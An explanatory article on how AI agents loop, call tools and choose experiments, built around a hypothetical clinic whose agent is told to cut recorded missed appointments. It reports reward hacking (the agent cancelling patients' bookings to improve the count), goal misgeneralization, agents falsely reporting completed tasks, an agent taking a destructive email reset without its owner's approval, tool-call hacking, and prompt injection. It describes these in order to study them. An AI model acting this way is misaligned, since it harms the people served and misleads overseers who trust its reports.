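# Agents that learn through tools and experiments, and what happens when their objective is only approximately right

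## What is an agent loop, and where does its objective come in?

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action towards an objective, and uses the result to choose the next action. This cycle is called the agent loop, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 handbook, likens it more to a thermostat than to a conversation. Most agents that companies now build are centred on a language model, which is a neural network trained on text. The model reads a record of what has happened so far and writes out what to do next. Such agents repair software, answer customers, search the scientific literature and run experiments.

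The loop separates an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define agents by this loop, which excludes single calls to a model, systems that only retrieve documents, and scripts that run the same steps in every situation. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* similarly distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses each step as it goes, from what it calls workflows, in which a programmer sets the steps in advance.

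A loop of this kind needs an objective. People can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the agent an instruction or a measure that comes close, and the agent works towards that. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt must make certain beforehand that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) developed this concern into a list of problems that researchers could study on the machine learning systems of the day.

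### The clinic

Too many patients at a hypothetical clinic miss their appointments, so the clinic sets an agent to work on the problem. The agent can read the bookings, send messages to patients, offer them travel vouchers and cancel appointments. The clinic wants patients to be seen, but it tells the agent to reduce the number of recorded missed appointments.

That last sentence states the intended goal, which is what the people who set the task want. The count of recorded misses is a proxy objective, the measure or instruction that the agent is given in place of that goal. The two agree for much of the agent's work. For example, when a reminder brings in a patient who had forgotten, the result is better by both standards. They differ on cancellations, because an appointment that the agent cancels beforehand can never be recorded as missed, but the patient still isn't seen. A proxy objective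 that ranks some outcomes differently from the intended goal, as this one does, is a misspecified objective.

The clinic was not necessarily careless. Its booking system counts missed appointments automatically, but a staff member has to call each patient to find out whether they got the care they needed. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a distinct source of problems, because a designer may know the correct objective, or have a way to check it case by case, and still lack the resources to check often. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It can ask people whether they have lost anything, but only occasionally.

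### Once round the loop

The agent starts with an observation, which is whatever information reaches it. In this case, that is the bookings and the record of who came. From observations it forms beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to hypotheses about the world, such as that patients forget, or that they remember but cannot pay for the journey. A language model rarely writes these probabilities down, and often its beliefs show only in what it does. If it sends every patient a reminder but no vouchers, for example, it probably believes that patients forget.

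The agent then makes a plan, a course of action that it intends to follow but may revise. Next it takes an action, which is anything it does to read or change the world outside the model. It acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "send message". Some actions are also experiments, because the agent takes them at least partly to learn which of several hypotheses is true. For example, if it offers vouchers to some patients and sends others only a reminder, their attendance gives evidence about whether forgetfulness or the bus fare keeps people away. The agent observes the result, updates its beliefs and repeats the loop.

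The code for an agent loop is short. The version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) keeps a running record called the state. At each step, the model reasons about the state and picks an action, and the environment carries out the action and returns an observation. The program adds the reasoning, action and observation to the state, summarising older steps when the record nears the limit of what the model can read. It then checks whether to stop.

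The model does only part of this work. The harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and returns the results, does the rest. Guo and colleagues point out that a model alone does not determine what it can observe, which actions it may take, where its long-term record is stored or how anyone checks the outcome. Whoever builds the harness decides those things. That person may have had no contact with the company that trained the model or the people who will give it tasks, which is one reason an agent's objective rarely has a single author.

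Harness builders also decide how much the agent may do before it sees the results of its actions. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that control robots, allows exactly one tool call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. The clinic's agent has some reason to be similarly cautious, since it cannot unsend a message.

### Four places where an objective enters

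The obvious one is the instruction, which is usually a sentence or two of ordinary language and omits most of what matters. The clinic did not write "and do not cancel people's appointments to improve the figures", because no receptionist would have needed to be told that.

The model's training used an earlier objective. Developers commonly adjust a model by reinforcement learning, in which they score its attempts and change it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. The clinic had no part in choosing this reward and probably does not know what it was. If the developers rewarded replies that human raters liked, the model may favour replies that please the reader, and a cheerful weekly summary can please a clinic manager more than an accurate one.

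While the agent works, an evaluator also scores it. The evaluator can be a suite of software tests, a metric, another model or a person. Anthropic says it is crucial for agents to get "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the result of running code, to assess their progress. This is sound advice, but a tool's result is true only of what the tool measures. If the clinic's weekly report leaves out the evening sessions, the score excludes patients whom the instruction plainly covers.

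Finally, some rule has to end the loop, and that rule works as an objective because it defines what counts as finished. Under a common convention, which *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* adopts from coding agents, the task ends when the model replies without calling a tool, so the model decides for itself when it is done. It can decide too early. VentureBeat describes an agent that stopped before several pieces of the code had been compiled, and the omission took days to catch. A loop can also run too long. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how a loop with no effective limit can keep triggering model and tool calls indefinitely. The sample program in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* guards against both problems. It ends the run when a separate check finds the goal met, hands the task to a person when recent steps show no progress, and limits steps and spending. Those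 limits keep the bill down but don't show whether the task succeeded.

In one feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user types a goal, such as "all the tests in this folder pass". That sentence is the instruction for the first turn. It is also the stop rule, because a second model judges after each turn whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the second model gives a reason, which the working agent uses as guidance for its next turn, so the sentence is also the basis of the running score. Anything the user leaves out of the sentence is therefore missing from three of the four objectives at once.

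The feature only partly achieves what VentureBeat presents as a formal separation between doing the task and evaluating it. Anthropic states in its documentation that the second model runs no commands and opens no files. It judges from the conversation alone, so it relies largely on what the working agent has chosen to run and report. If the condition is "all tests pass", the second model in practice checks whether the conversation shows all tests passing. These are equivalent when the agent runs the tests and prints the output. To help, Anthropic advises users to write into the condition how the agent should prove its claim and what it must leave untouched. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* adds that users should set an explicit cap, such as five tries.

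Each of the four can miss the intended goal, and they can also conflict with one another. Suppose the clinic's harness ends the task after one month with few recorded misses. The agent could satisfy that rule, and lower this month's score, by persuading patients who are unsure they can attend to rebook for the next month. But this might not reduce the number of misses over a year, in which case the agent would have met its stop rule and failed its instruction. None of these measures directly shows whether the patients saw a doctor.

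### One act, three causes

Suppose the staff discover that the agent has cancelled several appointments for people who needed them. Three different faults could have caused these cancellations, and fixing one would do little to fix the others.

The agent may have been wrong about the facts. Suppose the clinic gave it the right objective, the number of patients seen, but the agent took a code meaning "new address" to mean "has left the area". It then cancelled appointments to free places for people who could come, and would stop once it learned what the code meant. Amodei and colleagues describe this class of accident as one in which the formal objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs.

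Researchers who study the logs of failed agents already distinguish wrong beliefs from wrong objectives. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from such logs, separates misreading a tool's output from pursuing a wrong goal. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, classifies more than 3,600 failures. It counts wrong beliefs as logic failures. Its alignment failures include runs in which an agent pursued the wrong objective, invented information to fill a gap, or submitted a final output despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. The last of these is hard to attribute to ignorance. A language model assigned these labels, so they are only as reliable as its reading of the logs.

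The boundary is also blurred because the wrong goals in *AgentRx* arise when an agent misunderstands what its user intends, which is a false belief about a person instead of a booking. The clinic's agent need not have misunderstood anything. It can interpret the words of its instruction correctly, but those words don't fully express what the clinic wants.

A different fault may lie in what the agent learned during training. Suppose its developers rewarded it for the right thing, the number of patients seen, but trained it in simulated clinics with long waiting lists, where someone else filled every cancelled slot within the hour. Cancelling the appointments of patients who might not turn up always raised the number seen. The real clinic has no waiting list, but the agent keeps cancelling. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest early treatment of this fault.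 Under its definition, a system misgeneralizes its goal when it is still capable of the intended task in new conditions but competently pursues a different goal that worked equally well in training. The definition concerns behaviour and does not require the system to contain a goal in any inner sense.

Their main example comes from a simulated 3D world. The agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training an expert bot showed it the way. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it past the obstacles as skilfully as before and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. It would have scored better by standing still. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of ability and much less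 alarming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known case similar to the first, in which an agent rewarded only for collecting a coin at the end of a game level still ran to the end after the coin had moved.

More varied training can help. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent gathered apples in a grid with monsters and could collect shields for protection. Developers had trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough for it to see the grid without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200. The first agent created the unfamiliar conditions itself by destroying the monsters. Any agent that acts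 on its surroundings can change them in this way, so developers cannot count on conditions staying as they were in training.

In the remaining case, the agent has read every booking correctly and carries out the instruction, as it was trained to do. It cancels appointments because cancelled appointments do not count as missed. The objective is misspecified, and Amodei and colleagues observe that maximizing a wrong objective leads to harm even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data. They describe two ways this can happen. The first is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the proxy objective in a way that fails the intended goal, as the clinic's agent does by cancelling appointments. Their cleaning robot, rewarded for an office free of messes, might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The second is a side effect, such as the robot knocking over a vase because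 its objective does not mention vases. The clinic's instruction does not mention money, so an agent following it might spend the year's travel budget on patients who would have come anyway.

A misspecified objective is especially troublesome in an agent that learns by experiment, because learning does not correct the objective and may make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) illustrates this with a system that plans using two models, one that predicts what will happen next and one that rates how good it would be. If the ratings are biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal. The paper discusses ratings that the system learned for itself, but the reasoning also applies to an objective that people supplied. If an experiment showed the clinic's agent which patients were most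 likely to miss their appointments, the agent would learn whom to help with the bus fare and also whose appointments to cancel.

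## How do tools connect a language model to the world?

A language model can only produce text, so the clinic's agent cannot open the booking system itself. It has to write a request for the harness to open it.

### One tool call in full

The harness places a description of every tool in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it writes anything. Each description contains the tool's name, a sentence or two about what it does, and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts. This is usually the only information the model has about the tool, so an inaccurate description can mislead it.

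To find the patients who have not confirmed, the model writes:

`{"name": "find_bookings", "arguments": {"date": "2026-10-09", "confirmed": false}}`

The harness checks that the request fits the schema, runs the query and adds the answer to the record as text. The model reads the record again, with the answer now in it, and writes its next request. The run might go like this:

| Request | Text that comes back |
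|---|---|
| Find unconfirmed bookings for 9 October | 2 bookings: patient 2087 at 09:30, patient 3312 at 11:00 |
| Send patient 2087 a reminder | Accepted for delivery |
| Send patient 3312 a reminder | Error: no mobile number on file |

The agent now has to decide what to do about patient 3312. Its tools work equally well for asking a receptionist to look for a landline number and for cancelling the appointment, which would keep a possible miss out of the count.

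Many harnesses have the model write reasoning before each request. *ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) introduced this pattern, which alternates reasoning with actions so that each result can change the reasoning that follows. After the error, for example, the model might write that the patient probably has only a landline, and then search the contact records.

Developers once had to write a separate connection for every data source. Anthropic proposed a common standard in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Under the protocol, a program called a server offers tools. The harness gets a list of these tools from the server and sends it the model's requests. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits almost half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

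The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also recommends that the harness show the model any error it can act on, such as the missing mobile number. Models are less likely to recover when the request itself is faulty, for example when it names a tool that does not exist.

### Reading, changing and undoing

The agent can look up a booking without changing anything at the clinic, but sending a message or cancelling an appointment has effects. This distinction matters for learning as well as safety. The agent can study past attendance without affecting anyone's care, but to find out whether vouchers help, it has to offer them to some patients.

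The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer attach hints about how the tool behaves. A blog post on these hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists four properties they describe: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the developer attaches no hints, the harness is supposed to assume the riskier case for each property.

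None of the four quite captures whether an action is reversible. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. Sending a text message is additive because it deletes nothing, yet the clinic cannot take it back. Cancelling a booking deletes it, but staff can restore it if they notice before another patient takes the slot.

Hints can also be false, since a server's author can label a tool read-only when it deletes files. The same post therefore advises developers who need a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxes (isolated environments). The specification adds that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call.

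When an agent asks a person to confirm an action, it matters which person it asks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers probe a group of agents for two weeks in February 2026. One researcher told a secret to an agent she did not own, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked the researcher for confirmation, but not its owner, and lost access to its mail when it went ahead with the reset.

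### Keeping state over days and weeks

The context window is the amount of text a model can read at once, and an agent that runs for weeks will eventually fill it. Builders therefore keep much of the agent's state in files outside the model. The agents Shapira and colleagues studied ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works this way. One group of files holds the agent's operating instructions and details about its user, and the harness puts these into the prompt at every turn. The agent also keeps a file of long-term notes and a log for each day, which it can search. Before the harness compresses the record, it prompts the agent to save anything important. By default, the harness starts a turn every thirty minutes so the agent can work through a checklist when nobody is present.

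Deciding what to record is difficult. When the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it repeatedly answered emails it had already answered. They asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread emails, relying on the mailbox to track which ones it had handled. The agents could also edit all their files, including their operating instructions, so an agent may later follow instructions that it partly wrote itself.

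Connected systems can give an agent more to remember. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has had no sessions to link one call to another. For instance, a shopping tool might create a basket and return an identifier, which the model must then include whenever it adds an item. If a summary of the agent's earlier steps leaves out the identifier, the agent may have to start a new basket.

### Experiments in a laboratory

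Experimenting is easier in software than in a laboratory. An agent that edits a program can often run the tests in seconds, rerun them using almost no resources, and restore the old version if they fail. Laboratory experiments use up materials, take hours or days, and give slightly different results each time.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 small wells, and each plate tested 78 recipes four times. Software checked every design against the laboratory's constraints, robots mixed and measured the reactions, and the results went back to GPT-5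 for the next round. GPT-5 designed 480 plates in six rounds over six months.

The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best earlier one. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. The earlier figure comes from another team's published results, so the two recipes were not tested side by side.

Each round was slow by the standards of software, because the mixtures generally incubated for 20 hours, and for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. The results were also noisy at first. GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe on the same plate gave very different yields, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. Staff changed some of the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the median standard deviation for a plate fell to 17% of the mean.

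The instrument measured the test protein's green glow. The software converted this brightness into a concentration by comparing it with wells on the same plate that contained known amounts of the protein. Even a correct concentration applies only to the vessel used for the reaction. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. If GPT-5 had ranked the six finalists by their yield in those plates, this recipe would have come last.

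The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the researchers gave the model web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record, but they also improved the DNA and the cell extract for that round. When they tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, they could detect only nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that people still had to improve the protocols and handle the reagents. All the researchers were current or former employees of the two companies, which funded the work.

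### What can get lost on the way

For the first three rounds, the laboratory sent GPT-5 little more than the protein yields. From the fourth, it also sent reagent lot numbers, actual incubation times and a record of liquid-handling errors. Without that information, a good recipe that a robot had dispensed badly could look like a bad recipe. A mistake in the design can mislead in the same way. GPT-5 once made a unit-conversion error that left every well on one plate with only glucose and ribose. The plate produced no protein, and although that measurement was accurate, it wasn't a test of the recipes GPT-5 had intended.

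The clinic's agent could lose information at other points too. Harnesses often shorten long outputs to save space. If a query finds 160 bookings and the harness passes on only the first 100 without indicating that it left some out, the agent may conclude that it has dealt with everyone. The result may also be out of date, because the protocol lets a harness reuse a saved copy of a document for a period that the server sets, and a patient may cancel during that time.

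Some failures produce no error. If a messaging service returns "accepted for delivery" for a patient's reminder, that means only that the service took the message, and the patient may have since changed their number. The agent's own reports can also hide failures. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues documented, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not.

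A summary can omit the reason to doubt a result. Suppose the agent notes that ten of the twelve patients who received vouchers came to their appointments, but that staff had offered vouchers only to people who answered the phone. A summary might reduce this to "vouchers work". Two weeks later, the agent can't tell from the summary that the comparison was unfair, and it may spend the travel budget on vouchers.

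Tools can also bring in text that should not influence the agent. Language models follow instructions they find in what they read, and they cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in an email or a web page, an attack called prompt injection. The blog post on tool hints cites the software developer Simon Willison, who identified three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The clinic's agent has all three if it reads patients' replies, since it can already see the bookings and send messages. Removing any one tool might prevent this kind of theft, but the clinic would lose something useful whichever tool it removed.

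### Calling a tool without using the result

Even when a result arrives intact, the agent may not use it. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in agents that answer questions by searching several sources. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls. Neither reward requires the agent to use what the search returned. An agent can make a correctly formatted search, ignore the results, answer from memory and still get the full reward if the answer is correct. Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking.

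Ma and colleagues looked for it in two ways. First, they counted which tools the agents chose. DeepResearcher, an existing agent that they retrained with extra tools, sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which opens the pages a search finds. This is suggestive, but some questions can be answered from the short extracts that a search returns. Second, in a more direct test, they replaced the contents of a search result with the single word "content" and kept its format. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and would move on to the next point. They print one example and describe it as typical, but don't report how often this happened.

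Their remedy makes the agent account for each result. Every piece of retrieved text gets an identifier, and before the agent reasons further, it must state whether the last results were helpful and cite the ones it will use. Valid citations earn a reward. Since an agent could learn to add citations just as emptily as it searched, a further reward tests whether the evidence affects its verdict:

R = s(q′ − q)

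Here q is the probability the agent assigns to "helpful" after reading the real results, and q′ is the probability it assigns after the researchers alter them. If the agent called the real results helpful, the researchers replace the cited text with something irrelevant and set s to −1, so the agent earns more if this probability falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, earns 0.6. If the agent called the real results unhelpful, the researchers insert a passage that looks relevant and set s to +1, so the agent earns more if the probability rises. The inserted passage need not be true, so this part of the training teaches the agent to notice relevance but not to detect falsehoods.

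The last part of the reward scores the final answer. Early in training, this score depends mostly on whether another language model judges that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent improves, the score depends more on whether the answer is correct.

Ma and colleagues trained a fairly small model this way and tested it on seven sets of questions. When a language model judged the answers, their agent scored highest on all seven. On one set that requires combining facts from several articles, it scored 78.0, against 67.4 for DeepResearcher with the same tools. When they instead measured word overlap with the reference answers, other agents did slightly better on three of the seven sets. Training had rewarded the agent for answers that a language model judged correct, so its lead was clearer on the kind of score it had learned to maximise.

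Adding an irrelevant tool also reduced the agent's score less. When Ma and colleagues added a tool that was irrelevant to a set of biomedical questions, their agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. These results show that the training improved answers, but we can't tell from them how often either agent still ignored what it had retrieved, because the researchers did not repeat the blanked-result test on a large scale and count the failures.

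## How should an agent choose an experiment and learn from the result?

An agent that reads its results properly still has to decide how much each one should change its beliefs and which experiment to run next. Probability theory offers an ideal answer to both questions, and the clinic example is simple enough to work through in full. All its numbers below are invented.

Suppose patients miss appointments either because they forget or because they cannot travel, and the agent initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. It can send a trial reminder to one patient. That patient will come with probability 0.8 if the problem is forgetting, and 0.2 if the problem is travel, which is the chance that the patient would have found a lift anyway.

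### From a result to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each experiment. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a test of whether language models can follow the rule, write it for a sequence of experiments:

pₖ(θ) ∝ p(yₖ | θ, ξₖ) × pₖ₋₁(θ)

Here θ is a hypothesis, ξₖ is the k-th experiment and yₖ is its result. The agent's belief in θ before the experiment is pₖ₋₁(θ), the prior, and its belief afterwards is pₖ(θ), the posterior. The remaining term is the likelihood, the probability of this result if θ were true. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each hypothesis, then scales the products so they add up to 1.

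If the patient comes, the products are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for forgetting and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for travel. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the patient stays away, the probability of forgetting falls to 0.2 by the same calculation.

The posterior from one experiment is the prior for the next. In the clinic, each success multiplies the odds on forgetting by four and each failure divides them by four. Two successes raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.94, while a success and a failure leave it at 0.5. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the results are independent given the true cause. If a harness returns the record of one successful trial twice and the agent counts it as two trials, the agent reaches 0.94 when the evidence supports only 0.8.

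Beliefs that break the rules of probability can cost an agent money. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to the explanation that patients forget and 0.5 to the explanation that they cannot travel, although exactly one is true. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the first explanation is true, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. It would spend $1.10 and get back $1 either way. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and Filbry and colleagues use them to find incoherent beliefs in language models.

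### How much an experiment should teach

Before the trial, the agent doesn't know the result, but it can work out how much it expects to learn. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed a measure of this based on Claude Shannon's theory of information. He applied it to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world".

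Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses, and the unit is the bit. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, an 80:20 split has 0.72, and certainty has 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the amount by which the agent expects entropy to fall:

EIG(ξ) = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)]

E is the average over the possible results, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. Either result of the trial reminder leaves the agent with an 80:20 split, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

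The agent could instead run a telephone survey. Suppose the survey points to forgetting with probability 0.9 if patients forget and 0.1 if they cannot travel. Either result leaves a 90:10 split, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. By Lindley's measure, the survey is nearly twice as good as the trial.

The agent can also calculate the same figures from its uncertainty about the result. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the trial patient will come. Even if it knew the true cause, 0.72 bits would remain, because reminders sometimes fail and patients sometimes find a lift. Subtracting this noise again gives 0.28 bits. The subtraction matters because a coin toss is as unpredictable as the trial but provides no information about patients. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, describes a case in which the noise is the same for every experiment,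 so the agent can choose the experiment whose result it finds hardest to predict.

Expected information gain is now the dominant criterion for this kind of step-by-step design in many fields, according to *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022). *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) points out that researchers can define a gain for almost any quantity of interest. The agent could therefore gain a full bit by learning something of no use to the clinic, such as whether patients prefer blue or white envelopes.

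### What the answer is worth

Value of information counts only what could change the agent's choice, and measures the improvement by the agent's own objective. De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, gives the general formula in two steps. The first is the best the agent can expect with beliefs p:

V(p) = maxₐ Σ p(θ) U(a, θ)

U(a, θ) is the payoff from action a if hypothesis θ is true, and maxₐ means that the agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of an experiment is then the expected improvement in V:

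VoI(ξ) = E[V(posterior)] − V(prior)

Let the payoff be the number of missed appointments avoided in a month. Reminders avoid 10 if patients forget and none if they cannot travel. Travel vouchers avoid none if patients forget and 6 if they cannot travel. Without an experiment, the agent expects 5 from reminders and 3 from vouchers, so it sends reminders. The trial could change its mind:

| Trial result | Chance of this result | Belief that patients forget | Expected from reminders | Expected from vouchers |
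|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient comes | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Patient stays away | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 4.8 |

The agent would send reminders after a success and vouchers after a failure, for an average of (8 + 4.8) / 2 = 6.4, so the trial is worth 6.4 − 5 = 1.4 missed appointments. After the survey, the agent would expect 9 or 5.4, for an average of 7.2, so the survey is worth 7.2 − 5 = 2.2.

Both measures favour the survey, but they can differ. Suppose the agent runs the trial and it succeeds, which raises the probability of forgetting to 0.8. A second trial would yield an expected 0.18 bits more but would be worth nothing, because even a failure would only return the probability to 0.5, where the agent would still send reminders. If the first trial had failed, a second would yield the same expected 0.18 bits but would be worth 0.64, because a success would switch the agent from vouchers to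 reminders.

Ronald Howard gave a more striking example in a 1966 paper, reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). A company is bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would double it, adding 27/96.

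The range for the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range for the company's own cost, so learning it to the same precision takes one more bit. Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just below it and win the contract whenever winning looks profitable. Knowing its own cost lets the company avoid loss-making bids but gives it no control over whether it wins.

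Howard used the value of clairvoyance, or perfect information, as an upper limit on the value of any real experiment. For the clinic's agent, knowing the cause for certain would raise the expected payoff from 5 to 8, so no investigation of that cause can be worth more than 3 missed appointments.

The two measures coincide for one task, reporting beliefs. *Bayesian experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) describes a framework that José Bernardo proposed in 1979, in which the experimenter's only decision is which probabilities to report. The reward comes from a scoring rule that gives honest reports the highest expected score. If the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the value of an experiment equals its expected information gain, so an agent with only this task should maximise information. The clinic's agent has to choose between reminders and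 vouchers, and for that choice the two measures can differ.

### When to stop asking

Under De Lara's formula, the value of information is never negative. A result may be misleading, but the agent expects on average to do at least as well with it as without it, because the agent can always ignore the result. The formula leaves out any losses caused by running the experiment. If the survey kept the receptionist so busy that two more patients than usual missed their appointments, its net value would fall to 0.2, and the trial reminder would be the better choice.

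*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) turns this comparison into a stopping rule, under which researchers stop recruiting when the expected value of the next group's data falls below the cost per patient. But looking only one step ahead can end an investigation too early. After the clinic's first successful trial, one more trial is worth nothing, but two more are worth 0.45 together, because two failures in a row would make the agent switch to vouchers. Similarly, knowing both the cost and the rival bid adds 29/96 to the profit of Howard's bidder, which is more than the sum of the 1/96 and 27/96 that they add separately.

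The clinic example is also simplified because its agent values every avoided missed appointment equally. For a decision maker who dislikes risk, information can be "worth more" in two senses. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the rise in expected utility, a measure of satisfaction that accounts for this dislike, with the most the decision maker should pay for the information. In its example, two departments of one organisation face different gambles and share the same moderate dislike of risk. The first department's information raises utility more, but the second department should pay more for its own. The two measures are certain to rank information the same way across different decisions only when the decision maker is neutral about risk.

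### When the agent can cancel bookings

Suppose the agent can also cancel risky bookings, and its objective is the clinic's original one, fewer recorded missed appointments. Cancelling removes 12 misses from the record whether patients forget or cannot travel. Reminders would avoid at most 10, even if the agent were certain that patients forget. The agent will therefore cancel the bookings regardless of what an experiment shows, so the value of every experiment about the cause falls to 12 − 12 = 0. The trial would still provide 0.28 bits of information and the survey 0.53, but the agent now has a reason to skip them if they take any time or money. The patients whose bookings it cancels are not seen, and nobody finds out why they were missing appointments.

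Adding an option doesn't always have this effect. Suppose the agent could instead book taxis, which would prevent 10 missed appointments if patients cannot travel and none if they forget. It would then have more reason to find out which problem it faces.

| Options | Value of the trial | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders, vouchers | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Reminders, vouchers, taxis | 3.0 | 4.0 |
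| Reminders, vouchers, cancelling (removes 7) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reminders, vouchers, cancelling (removes 12) | 0 | 0 |

Mark Whitmeyer's *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) explains the difference. Gaining a single new action makes information more valuable to an agent only if the agent's best choice becomes more sensitive to what it learns. Taxis make the choice more sensitive, while cancelling at 12 makes it completely insensitive. Removing an action can make information more valuable only if it leaves the agent with, in effect, a totally new decision. Forbidding cancellation does this in the clinic, because the agent would never have used reminders or vouchers while it could cancel.

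The third row of the table may be more worrying than the fourth. If cancelling removes only 7 misses, the agent still has a reason to run the survey. It will send reminders if the survey points to forgetfulness, but if the survey points to travel, it will cancel the appointments of the people who needed help with the fare. The agent would appear to investigate carefully before acting, and the clinic would have to look at the cancellations to notice anything wrong.

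A wrong objective can also lead an agent to value answers to new questions. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 50% chance that the booking system leaves cancelled appointments out of the count, so cancelling would remove either 12 misses or none. The survey is now worth 1.5 and the trial 1.0, but the most valuable thing the agent could learn is how the system counts cancellations, which is worth 2.5 even though it does nothing for patients. The agent could easily find out by cancelling a booking and checking the count. Its objective penalizes this by at most one recorded miss and doesn't count the patient's lost appointment.

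A misspecified objective therefore changes which questions an agent asks and how it uses the answers. For example, the agent has no reason to ask whether the clinic minds the cancellations. An agent that treats its objective as settled cannot improve its score by learning that people wanted something else, unless it expects them to interfere.

### Exploration and exploitation

The trial and the survey come before the agent's main decision. Often, though, an agent can learn about an action only by taking it. It must then choose between exploitation, taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration, taking another action to find out whether it is better.

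Suppose reminders reliably prevent 5 missed appointments a week. Vouchers would prevent 8 a week if the fare is the main obstacle and none otherwise, and the agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it is. One week of vouchers would show whether the fare is the main obstacle, but the agent expects that week to prevent only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 missed appointments, compared with 5 for reminders. After that, it can keep using vouchers if they work and return to reminders if they don't. This raises the number it expects to prevent in each later week from 5 to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.9.

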